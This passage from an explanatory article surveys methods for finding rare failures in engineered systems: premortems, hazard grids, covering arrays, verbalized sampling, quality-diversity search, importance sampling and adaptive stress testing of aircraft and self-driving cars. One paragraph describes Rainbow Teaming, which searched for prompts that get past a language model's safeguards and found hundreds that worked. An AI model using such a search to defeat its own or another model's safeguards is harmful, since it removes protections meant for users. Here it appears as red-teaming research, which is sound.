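The evidence that this happens with hazard lists is indirect. A direct test would give one group of engineers the model's list at the start and another group the same list after they had written their own, then compare what each group added. Until someone runs that test, it is safer for engineers to write their own list first. This takes little extra effort and shows how much the two lists overlap. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI assistance in safety engineering, cites research on "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think for themselves before they accept a machine's answer. These steps can reduce overreliance on AI.

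A model can still be valuable as a second analyst if it misses different hazards than the engineers do. Suppose engineers and a model each list 20 of a system's 200 rare hazards. If the two choose independently, their lists will share about two hazards and together cover about 38. If 18 of the model's 20 are already on the engineers' list, the total is only 22. Scores for validity or similarity can't show which case is closer to the truth. Even if a model adds something to each company's list, companies that all consult the same model will also share its omissions.

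A model may also help engineers by giving them claims to criticize. Diemert and Weber reported that reading ChatGPT's explanations, including incorrect ones, made them think critically and often led to insights that were not in the answers. They did not measure this effect, and they were experienced analysts who could spot the errors. Gangopadhyay and colleagues describe several papers that use models only to find objections to a safety argument that people have already written. This carries less risk of anchoring because the engineers have done their own thinking first.

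*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) aims to bring hazard analysis to software teams that seldom do it. It proposes that a language model carry out much of a modified STPA while people oversee the critical steps, partly because experienced safety engineers are scarce and the work is slow. Such a team would probably be better off with an incomplete list of hazards than with none, but without an experienced engineer it would struggle to notice which hazards the model had left out.

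## Methods for generating uncommon scenarios

When asked in general terms how a system could fail, engineers and language models both tend to list familiar failures. A safety team can get different answers by stating that the system has already failed, asking about one small part of it at a time, or ruling out the obvious answers. These methods also produce many impossible scenarios, which the team has to filter out.

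### Premortems

In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has failed and explains why. In the procedure that psychologist Gary Klein set out in 2007, the leader goes through the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone, each person writes down every reason they can think of, including any they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

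*The premortem*, an online chapter on the method, retells one of Klein's examples. A military team was developing software to plan air campaigns. During the premortem, someone who had been silent until then pointed out that the algorithms would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem got people to share what they already knew, but it did not lead anyone to imagine a new failure.

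The evidence usually cited for premortems is a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. People gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when it was only a possibility. Certainty mattered more than whether the event was in the past or future. Klein described the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons, but *The premortem* points out that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

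Even if the increase applied equally to rare causes, it would help only a little. In the earlier example, where five engineers each have a 5% chance of thinking of a rare cause, the group's chance of listing that cause would rise from 23% to 29%.

Later studies measured other effects. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its drawbacks did. Lower confidence may help a team that thinks its list is complete, but it adds nothing to the list.

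In a 2016 experiment, Gallop and Bischoff divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or premortems. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel scored the risks without knowing which method had produced them. The premortem teams found more risks that scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. They were also better at finding the serious risks that people had missed in the real project that the exercise was based on.

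This is better evidence than a comparison with an expert's list, because the answers came from real events. But 101 people make only about 20 teams, or about ten for each method, and all the teams worked on the same case.

Premortems can also introduce a bias. *Problems with Premortems* (2021), a poster on a series of psychology studies, reports that they reduce overconfidence but lead people to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. An engineering team might list storms and careless customers but leave out its own design errors, which it could fix more easily. A leader could counter this by adding to the scenario that the weather was fine, the suppliers delivered good parts and the customers followed the instructions.

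If a team repeatedly gives a language model the same premise, the model may explain every failure with the same story. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked a model for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", it kept writing about a woman called Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold.

### Asking about one cell of a grid at a time

A team can divide the system into a grid and ask about each cell, instead of asking for a list of failures. Suppose a delivery robot has eight functions: locating itself, detecting obstacles, planning a route, driving, crossing roads, obeying a remote operator, charging and handing over parcels. The team considers seven deviations for each function, much as a HAZOP team uses guide words. The robot might not perform the function at all, or might perform it too much, too little, too early, too late, in reverse or on the wrong thing. Each deviation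 could happen in any of four states: delivering, waiting, charging or under repair. That gives 8 × 7 × 4 = 224 questions.

The grid should help a language model because, as Zhang and colleagues argue, different prompts lead a model to different typical answers. A model that always gave its most typical answer would name only one failure however often a team asked what could go wrong with the robot, but it could name up to 224 if the team asked about each of the grid's 224 cells.

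These invented answers show how a team and a model might fill in three of the cells:

| Cell | Team | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over the parcel too early while delivering | The operator's video lags, so the operator opens the lid while the robot is still on the road | The lid opens before the robot arrives, and somebody steals the parcel |
| Detects an obstacle too late while charging | Not applicable, because the robot is parked | A cat is asleep against the robot, which drives off before its sensors have restarted |
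| Locates the wrong thing while under repair | A technician swaps two robots' radios, and each robot reports the other's position | A software error gives the wrong position |

The team dismissed a cell that seemed silly, and the model gave a vague answer to a question that required knowledge of the workshop. At five minutes per cell, the team would need almost 19 hours to finish the grid, and would probably dismiss more cells as people got tired. A model could fill in every cell within minutes. But if it gave three scenarios per cell, an engineer would need over 22 hours to check all 672 scenarios at two minutes each, which is longer than the team would take to fill in the grid itself.

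Some evidence suggests that such prompts help. The Danish engineers found more disturbances when their worksheets listed common causes. Diemert and Weber got useful answers from ChatGPT by using STPA's guide words, although many of the answers also contained errors.

A grid leaves out any function that nobody listed. A robot waiting outside a house may block a ramp that a wheelchair user needs, but few engineers would list "being an obstacle" among its functions. Several people can list the functions separately and combine their lists, which takes little extra work because each new function adds only 28 questions. A language model can also suggest how to divide the system. SimpleStrat, a method that Wong and colleagues published in 2024, has a language model divide the possible answers into groups, then picks a group at random and asks the model for an answer from that group.

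Each cell also contains only one deviation. The 224 cells form 24,976 pairs, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about a year of full-time work.

### Covering arrays

Testers can cover many pairs of conditions at once with a covering array. Suppose they want to test the robot in dry weather and rain, by day and by night, on empty pavements and crowded ones. There are eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of conditions:

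| Test | Weather | Light | Pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Empty |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Crowded |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Crowded |
| 4 | Rain | Night | Empty |

Covering every pair of values instead of every full combination saves more tests as the number of factors grows. Ten factors with four values each have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. But they have only 45 pairs of factors, each with 4 × 4 = 16 value pairs, for a total of 720. One test includes 45 value pairs, so covering all 720 takes at least 16 tests. Software can usually cover them in about 30. Thirty tests chosen at random would miss about 100 value pairs.

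Whether pairs are enough depends on how many conditions it takes to cause a failure. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo compared failure reports from several kinds of software:

| Software | One condition | Up to two | Up to three | Most conditions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 4 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |
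| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| NASA distributed database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 4 |

Testing every pair of conditions could have triggered between 70% and 97% of the reported failures. Kuhn and colleagues argued that if no failure needs more than n conditions, testing every combination of n conditions is effectively as good as testing everything. With ten factors that have four values each, covering every combination of values for each group of three factors would take at least 64 tests, and for each group of six, at least 4,096.

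Failure reports probably understate how many failure modes need several conditions, just as accident records miss rare failures. If each condition is present in 10% of uses, independently of the others, a failure that needs two of them can occur in one use in 100. A failure that needs six can occur in only one use in a million, so it is much less likely to be reported. The table shows that most failures users see have few causes, but a product may contain many failure modes that need more conditions and that nobody has encountered yet.

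A covering array treats each test as a set of conditions, so it can miss failures that depend on the order or timing of those conditions. For example, a robot whose battery runs low before it reaches a road faces a different problem from one whose battery runs low halfway across. Testers also have to choose a few values for each factor. If they test at 0°C and 20°C, they may miss a sensor that mists up only at 5°C.

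A team can use the array to write questions before it has a robot to test. One way is to give a person or a model all ten conditions from a test and ask what could go wrong. A real test would automatically expose the robot to all 45 pairs of conditions, but a reader has to notice which pair is dangerous, and the models in Iqbal's trial often missed dangerous combinations. Asking about each pair separately avoids this problem but requires 720 questions.

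### Verbalized sampling or a plain list

A simpler approach changes how a model presents its answers. In the verbalized sampling prompt from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks for five answers, each with a numerical probability, sampled either from the full range of answers or from the tails, where each answer has a probability below 0.10. Instead of the stories about Elara, the method produced stories about an email from a departing friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

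Verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one piece at a time. Variety increased further as the researchers lowered the probability threshold in tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a safety team would probably ask for a list anyway, so comparing the method with a list is more useful. Volunteers rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

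| Task | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the improvement came from asking for a list.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* compared verbalized sampling, which asks a model for answers along with their probabilities, to a plain request to list all possible answers. The score is the total quality of the distinct answers, divided by the highest total possible for that number of answers. On simple questions, such as naming a country in North America, Llama 3.1 8B scored 89% with the plain list and 90% with verbalized sampling after 50 answers. GPT-4o scored 90% and 84%. On open-ended requests, such as one for a funny joke, Llama scored 26% and 24% after 200 answers, and GPT-4o scored 25% and 20%. The researchers concluded that verbalized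 sampling was about as good as the plain list, if not worse, and left it out of their main experiments.

This comparison does not settle whether verbalized sampling can help find rare failures. Both models are old, and Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from the method as smaller ones. More importantly, the prompts in the later comparison did not ask for answers below a probability threshold, the part of the method that most directly targets rare ones. Until someone tests the threshold on hazard lists, a plain request for every failure is a reasonable starting point because it is simpler.

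The threshold may exclude few answers when a problem has many possible ones. If a model has 200 equally likely answers, each has a probability of 0.5%, so asking for answers below 10% excludes none of them. A team could set the threshold at 0.1%, but nobody has shown that a model can reliably tell a 0.1% answer from a 1% answer.

Engineers should not read the probabilities a model states as failure rates. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name American states and give each a probability, its figures closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. A probability of 2% beside a failure may therefore reflect how often people write about that failure. A team could still use the figures to review the obscure answers first.

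### Excluding known answers and using several models

A team can also give the model a list of the failures already found and tell it not to repeat them. In the earlier example of a model that can produce 10 familiar failures and 1,000 rare ones, this could raise the number of rare failures in a list of 30 from 20 to 30, but the list would still omit 970 of the rare ones.

After a team excludes the common answers, real models still favor some of the remaining ones over others. Requests for unusual fruit in Parikh's census mostly produced durian and rambutan, and a model told not to mention a stuck sensor may likewise turn to the next most familiar failure. The team can add each new answer to the exclusions and ask again, but the exclusions may narrow what the model suggests next, just as earlier items in a list can.

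Excluding a whole type of failure may work better. A team could tell the model to assume that every part of the methanol tank works as designed and everyone follows the instructions, then ask how methanol could still escape. This would rule out most entries in an FMEA and point towards problems like the waves that kept switching the Danish pump on and off.

Using several models seems an obvious way to get more variety, but the gains can be small. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* collected 50 answers from each model to each of 200 everyday requests, using a plain list prompt. The table shows four of the models, with quality scored from 1 to 10 by a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings:

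| Model | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 42.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.2 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.7 | 4.4 |

OLMo 2 1B, a very small model by current standards, gave by far the most distinct answers, but also the worst ones. A team that chose a model only for the variety of its answers might get a long list of impossible failures.

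In a smaller test on ten of the requests, the researchers divided a fixed total of 50 answers among randomly chosen models. One model gave an average of 35.9 distinct answers, and five together gave 39.1. When they started with the best models, using more than two did not improve the score. The models also differed in which requests they handled well. Picking the best open model for each request would have raised the score from 23.8% to 33.0%, but that requires scoring every model's answers first. A program trained to predict the best model reached 26.3%.

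These figures apply to a fixed number of answers. A team that asks five models for 50 failures each will probably get more distinct failures than it would from one model, but it will have 250 answers to read.

### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search looks for the best example of every type instead of the best example overall. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced a widely used version called MAP-Elites, which they applied to problems such as robot design. It stores its results in an archive, a grid in which each cell holds one solution. To search for failure scenarios, a program could work as follows:

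1. The team chooses the grid, such as the 224 cells for the delivery robot.
2. A language model writes some scenarios, and the program puts each one in the cell it matches.
3. The program picks a stored scenario at random and asks the model to change something about it.
4. A judge, which may be another model, scores the new scenario and decides which cell it belongs to.
5. If that cell is empty, or if the new scenario scores higher than the one already there, the program stores the new one. Otherwise it discards it.
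6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5, often thousands of times.

Suppose the archive contains a scenario in which the robot's radio fails and the robot stops in the road. The judge gave this scenario 9 out of 10 for plausibility. The model changes it so that the radio works, but a football crowd overloads the mobile network and the operator's command to stop arrives 40 seconds late. The new scenario scores only 5, but the cell for commands that arrive too late during a delivery is empty, so the program stores it. If the program had ranked all the scenarios together and kept the top 200, dozens of versions of the radio failure might have taken the places on the list and excluded the football crowd scenario.

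The program may later create new scenarios from the stored one, for example by replacing the crowd with a power cut that disables the network across the whole city and leaves every robot without an operator at once. A model asked directly for failures might never have suggested this scenario.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to look for prompts that get past a language model's safeguards. It sorted the prompts in its archive by kind of harm and style of attack, and found hundreds that worked. The program could test each prompt by sending it to the target model and having a judge read the reply. A team with only a description of a robot can't test scenarios this way, so unless it can run each one in a simulator, it has to score them on its own opinion of what might happen.

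The archive also has the same limits as the grid. If nobody thought of "being an obstacle" as a function, the search has no cell for it. Some cells may have no real failure that fits them, and the search will fill those with the most convincing false scenario it finds. Because a cell stores only one scenario, the search will discard a different late-command failure that scores 4. The team could allow several scenarios per cell, but would have more to read.

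### Choosing which scenarios to read

Most of these methods can generate far more scenarios than a team's engineers have time to check. The team can shorten the list by having a model score each scenario for plausibility and discarding those with low scores, but this may remove the scenarios the team was looking for, because rare failures often sound implausible.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 scenarios. A filter keeps 95% of the familiar real failures, 30% of the rare real ones and 10% of those that could not happen:

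| | Written | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and real | 100 | 95 |
| Rare and real | 60 | 18 |
| Could not happen | 840 | 84 |
| Total | 1,000 | 197 |

The filter would discard 42 of the 60 rare failures, but the engineers would not notice. They would probably be pleased with the filter, because at two minutes per scenario it would cut checking time from 33 hours to less than seven, and it would raise the share of real failures among the scenarios they check from 16% to 57%.

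These numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect the problem. A judge trained on human ratings may learn the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues found in such ratings. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, reward-model scores fell as lists got longer. The later answers may have been worse, or the reward model may have scored some of them lower because they were unusual. The study cannot separate these explanations because it has no other measure of quality for open-ended questions.

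Removing duplicates first would save time without requiring a judgement of plausibility, but it can also introduce errors. In the same study, the program that identified duplicates agreed with people's judgements 79% of the time on one set of answers and 88% on another. A single word, such as "high" or "low", can separate a dangerous scenario from a harmless one, so grouping similar scenarios for an engineer to read together is safer than deleting all but one.

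A team can also ask the judge whether any step in a scenario contradicts the design, such as methanol flowing through a pipe that does not exist. This is narrower than asking how plausible the scenario is, which mixes up whether something can happen with how often it does. A scenario with no contradictory step would stay on the list however unlikely it sounded. This check should remove many of the impossible scenarios, but the judge will make mistakes if the description of the system is incomplete.

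Gallop and Bischoff's panel scored creativity separately from plausibility, but a risk had to pass 70 on both to count as a quality risk, so one that scored 95 for creativity and 60 for plausibility would have failed. A safety team could send such scenarios to an engineer instead of discarding them, especially if the harm would be severe. The team could also keep the best few from each cell of a grid. Checking one scenario from each of the 224 cells would take about seven and a half hours.

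Whatever filter it uses, the team should check a random sample of the rejected scenarios. In the example, 47 of the 803 rejected scenarios are real. An engineer who read a random 40 of the 803, which would take 80 minutes, would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one real scenario. If the engineer found none, about 60 of the rejected scenarios could still be real, by the rule of three. The team should therefore keep the rejected scenarios and search them after any incident to see whether the filter had discarded a description of it.

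## Searching simulations for rare failures

A team with a computer simulation of its system can run a scenario instead of guessing whether it could happen. The simulator can also generate the scenarios. For a delivery robot, it might draw the weather, the traffic and the movements of passers-by at random, each with a realistic probability, and then calculate what the robot would do. When a failure is rare, almost every run ends safely, so engineers have found ways to steer the runs towards failure.

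Stanford AI Lab's *Black box safety validation* separates three goals for such a search: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the overall probability of failure. A program that finds a crash within minutes may not show whether that crash would happen once a week or once in a million years.

### Importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure's probability is Monte Carlo simulation, in which the tester runs the simulator many times and counts the failures. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of run *x* in ordinary use, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of failure, *μ*, is the sum over all possible runs:

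*μ* = Σ *f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)

If a system fails with a small probability *μ*, the share of failures in *n* simulated runs will typically have a relative error of about 1/√(*nμ*). Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) show that reducing this error to 10% requires *n* = 100/*μ* runs. That is 100 million runs for a one-in-a-million failure and 100 billion for a one-in-a-billion failure.

Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing runs from a proposal distribution, *q*(*x*), in which the failure is common. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by *q*(*x*) does not change the total:

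*μ* = Σ *f*(*x*) × (*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) × *q*(*x*)

The tester can therefore draw runs from *q*, give each failure a weight of *w* = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and average the weights over all runs, counting safe runs as zero. The weight corrects for how much more often the failure occurs in the simulation than in reality. The method works only if *q* gives some probability to every run that could fail.

Suppose the robot crashes whenever a flooded kerb, a low battery and a dog coincide. As in the earlier example of joint conditions, each is independently present 1% of the time, so the probability of a crash is one in a million. If the tester raises each condition's probability to 46.4%, all three will coincide in about a tenth of runs (0.464³ ≈ 0.1). Every crash then has the same weight:

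*w* = 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001

In 900 runs, the robot will crash about 90 times, which gives an estimate of 90/900 × 0.00001, or one in a million. The relative error is √(0.9/(900 × 0.1)), or 10%. The tester would need 100 million plain runs to get the same precision.

Without the weights, the tester would conclude that the robot crashes on a tenth of its trips. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn that speeding up a simulation may make its probabilities misleading (*Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, slides from NASA's Ames Research Center).

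A perfect proposal distribution would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities, and a single run would give the exact probability of failure. But a tester would need to know that probability already to construct the distribution.

### How a poor proposal can mislead

Owen gives the example of estimating how likely a software project with ten tasks is to take more than 70 days, when the average is about 18. This happened in two of 10,000 ordinary simulation runs. Owen first tried making every task four times as long on average. That produced many late projects, but one of the 10,000 runs had 43% of the total weight, so the estimate depended largely on that run.

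A tester can detect this problem by calculating the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Owen's 10,000 runs had an effective sample size of about 4.9. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 runs, the effective sample size was about 7,470 and the estimated probability was 0.000032, with a standard error of about 1%. The plain runs, which produced two late projects, had given an estimate about six times as high.

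The effective sample size does not reveal a failure that the proposal hardly ever produces. Suppose the robot also crashes when snow, a parked van and a weak radio signal coincide, and that each of these is also present in 1% of runs. The true probability of a crash is then two in a million. A tester who does not know about the second combination will still make only the flooded kerb, the low battery and the dog more common. In 900 runs, the tester has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing the second crash. The tester will almost certainly see about 90 crashes of the first kind, all with equal weights, and report a probability of one in a million, half the true figure, with an error of 10%. Nothing in the results will look wrong.

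Importance sampling is still correct on average, but more than 99.9% of testers will get the low figure. In the rare test that includes the second crash, that crash will have an average weight of 1 instead of 0.00001 and will push the estimate hundreds of times too high.

Making every unusual condition more common can require far more runs than plain simulation. If the tester has listed 50 conditions and raises the probability of each to 46.4%, a typical run will include about 23 at once. Such runs almost never happen in reality, so their weights are close to zero. An accurate estimate needs runs in which the dangerous conditions occur without most of the others, and this approach seldom produces any. For the first crash alone, a relative error of 10% would take about 2 quadrillion runs, 20 million times as many as plain simulation needs.

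Testers can partly protect themselves by using a mixture of proposals, one for each way the system can fail. Owen cites a study of an electricity grid with about 5,000 failure modes, but adds that a mixture covers only the modes "that we know of". Testers can also draw, say, a tenth of the runs from ordinary conditions, which stops any weight from exceeding 10 and so limits how far a single run can distort the estimate. But if only one ordinary run in a million ends in a crash, a single crash with a weight of 10 would still make an estimate from 900 runs thousands of times too high. The 90 ordinary runs would also be very unlikely to include a crash.

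### The cross-entropy method

Testers often don't know which conditions to change. The cross-entropy method learns a proposal from the runs themselves, provided that the simulator can measure how close each run came to failure. *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) describes the usual procedure:

1. Draw some runs from the current proposal and rank them by how close they came to failure.
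2. Use the worst 10%, for example, to set a temporary definition of failure.
3. Change the proposal to make runs like those more common, using the weights to correct for the current proposal.
4. Repeat until the temporary definition reaches the real one.

Suppose a crane tips over if the strongest gust in a run exceeds 60 km/h. These gusts follow a bell curve with an average of 30 km/h and a standard deviation of 6, so the crane tips once in about 3.5 million runs. The method would shift the average gust as follows:

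| Round | Average gust in the proposal | Windiest 10% of runs start at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| 2 | 40.5 km/h | 48.2 km/h |
| 3 | 49.9 km/h | 57.6 km/h |
| 4 | 58.8 km/h | Above 60 km/h |

By the fourth round, the crane tips in about 42% of runs. The tester can then stop adjusting the proposal distribution and use it for importance sampling. About 600 more runs would give a relative error of 10%, whereas plain Monte Carlo sampling would need 350 million.

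The method can find one kind of failure and miss another. Owen tried it on two random measurements. The proposal moved towards the right region when failure required both measurements to exceed a limit. When either one was enough, there were two failure regions, but the proposal moved towards only one of them, and the estimate was about half of what it should have been. A tester could similarly miss that a crane can also tip because of an uneven load.

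*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applied the method to self-driving cars. It argues that nobody can fully define correct driving, since a car may have to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. Instead, it measures how close the car came to a collision, in seconds, and estimates the probability that this time falls below a safety threshold in normal traffic.

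### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck's *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, which avoids the need for a proposal distribution that targets the failure directly. For example, the chance of 20 heads in a row is about one in a million, but each head, given the ones before it, has a chance of one half.

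*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) explains how this works when the stages are not obvious. The program starts with 1,000 ordinary runs and keeps the 100 that came closest to failure. The line between those 100 and the rest becomes the first threshold, which an ordinary run has about a 10% chance of passing.

The program then makes small random changes to the 100 runs to produce 900 more. It favours changes that are likely in reality and rejects any that take a run back below the threshold. This gives 1,000 runs past the first threshold, and the worst 100 of those set the next threshold. When at least a tenth of the runs are real failures, the program stops and multiplies the probabilities of all the stages together.

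Zuev tested the method on a problem with a known answer of about one in 10 billion. It took nine thresholds and 9,100 runs. In the last set of 1,000, 158 runs were failures, which gives:

0.1⁹ × 0.158 = 0.000000000158

This estimate is about 58% too high, but plain simulation would have needed a trillion runs to reach a relative error of 10%. With 9,100 plain runs, the tester would almost certainly have seen no failures. Au and Beck tried the method on a model of a five-storey building in an earthquake, where shaking that almost causes damage is a useful guide to shaking that does.

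Some failures have no such near misses. If the robot ignores an operator's command only when an internal counter overflows, runs in which it passes closer and closer to pedestrians will not lead the search to that failure. *Subset sampling method*, a documentation page for the statistics library OpenTURNS, warns that the method does not always converge on the true probability and recommends using any knowledge of the system's physical behavior.

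Researchers are still working on methods for systems with several separate ways to fail. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling. Long sequences of decisions are also difficult, because each decision adds random variables. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, say that earlier importance sampling methods do not scale to such systems. Their method learns a proposal distribution that changes with the state of the simulation.

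### Stress-testing an aircraft warning system

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. A search that ignores likelihood can find many crashes that engineers learn nothing from, such as one in which an oncoming car swerves across the road at the last moment.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to prevent mid-air collisions. When two aircraft are about 20 to 40 seconds from a possible collision, the system tells the pilots whether to climb or descend. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

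The search program controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. It received a reward for each simulated flight:

- a fixed bonus if the aircraft nearly collided
- a penalty equal to their closest distance if they did not
- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of what the pilots had just done

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program scored highest when it found the near collision that needed the least unusual flying. The distance penalty guided the search because it was smaller for a miss of 600 feet than for a miss of a mile.

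The program chose what to try next using Monte Carlo tree search, which scores each option at each point in the flight:

score = average reward so far + *c* × √(ln *N*/*n*)

Here *N* is the number of times the search has reached that point, *n* is the number of times it has tried that option, and *c* is a constant. An option gets a high score if it has done well or if the program has hardly tried it.

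Using the search, Lee and colleagues found near collisions in 18 of 100 situations with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. They chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, so these figures are not estimates of how often ACAS X fails. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft situations, plain simulation with the same computing time produced no near collisions.

Most of the near collisions had several causes. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted. The pilot then began climbing from below the other aircraft, and the system changed its instruction too late. The crossing would have been harmless without the pilot's delay. The aircraft were also turning towards each other.

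With three aircraft, the search found a flaw in the system's design. Pairs of aircraft coordinate which will climb and which will descend, and in rare cases all three receive conflicting messages. The system then directs them all to fly at the same vertical speed, so they converge without moving apart in height. The developers already knew about this problem, but the search program could find it without anyone describing it, because it ran the real warning software.

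Lee and colleagues also searched for situations in which one system failed and another did not. In 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 paths on which aircraft nearly collided with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. When they searched for near collisions that happened with TCAS but not with ACAS X, they found 39. A company could use the same method to check whether an update has introduced new failures.

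The search found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft situations, but this doesn't prove that none was possible. Not every failure it found mattered in practice. In one case, it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. The simulator also omitted traffic alerts, which warn pilots about nearby aircraft before the system gives any instruction, so some of the sudden manoeuvres the search found were even less likely than it calculated.

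Other omissions made the simulated flights safer than real ones. Sensors had no noise, and pilots always obeyed the warning system's instructions after a short delay. In 2002, an airliner and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The warning system had told the airliner's crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. A search could not have found that accident in a simulator where pilots always obey the warning system.

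### Driving simulations

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. The failures it found were more likely than those found by tree search, and finding them took less computation. City traffic is still harder to search than an encounter between two aircraft, because a car may meet dozens of other road users over a long drive.

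In 2022, Liu and Feng described how this "curse of rarity" gets worse as the number of variables grows. The error of importance sampling can increase exponentially with that number, so most tests of self-driving cars that used it covered only short stretches of road with a few other vehicles. Neural networks handle many variables better, but learn slowly when almost every example is safe. Liu and Feng suggested training only on dangerous examples, including near misses so that the network could also learn from cars that avoided a crash. Even in a drive that ends in a crash, most moments are routine and should be left out.

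Feng, Liu and colleagues put this into practice in a 2023 paper in *Nature*. They trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time but make a dangerous move, such as cutting in sharply, when it was most likely to expose a weakness in the car under test. They trained the drivers only on the critical moments, and weighted the test results to correct for dangerous moves being more common than in real traffic. The team reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. Human drivers travel roughly 100 million miles between fatal crashes, and at those rates, testing equivalent to that distance would take between 1,000 and 100,000 miles of simulated driving.

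Any errors in the traffic model remain after the speed-up. Suppose the model has other drivers running a red light in front of the car once in 100,000 junctions, when the true rate is once in 20,000. The simulation will then underestimate the resulting crashes fivefold, because every weight depends on *p*(*x*), which comes from the model. More runs will reduce the sampling error but won't correct this underestimate. Liu and Feng warned that small errors in such probabilities could be fatal, and developers have the least data about the rarest behaviour.

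*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) credits learned searches with exposing failures in self-driving cars, but notes that reinforcement learning often has sparse rewards, meaning the program seldom gets feedback. It proposes using a map of the danger around the car to provide feedback at every moment.

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies safety, describes a procedure that finds the region where failure is likely, concentrates tests there, and then certifies a limit on the probability of failure. The procedure guides the tests with a surrogate, an approximation of the system that is faster to run. This could save a lot of computation, but if the surrogate misses an important region, the concentrated tests may miss it too.

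### Events that nobody put in the simulator

A search can combine the parts of a simulator in ways its designers never imagined, but it can't add parts they left out. If the simulated pavements have no dogs, the search will never find a crash involving a dog. The designers also decide when a run ends and what counts as a failure.

An accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, shows why the end of a simulation run matters. A human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, which is often sensible after a minor collision. But the woman was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software the following month.

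Many searches would have missed the dragging in the second part of this accident, whatever Cruise's own simulations covered. Lee and colleagues ended each simulated flight as soon as the aircraft nearly collided. A driving simulator that did the same would stop at the first impact, before the car began to pull over. To find the dragging, it would need to keep running, include a person trapped under the car, and model what the sensors could detect in that situation.

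Engineers could add all of this once somebody had thought of it. They could find such gaps by applying the methods for listing failures to the simulator as well as to the car. For example, a team that combined the guide word "too early" with "drive away after a collision" might have asked who could still be in the way. The team could then simulate that situation on thousands of streets to estimate how often the car would make the same mistake.

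## Measuring rare failures in language models

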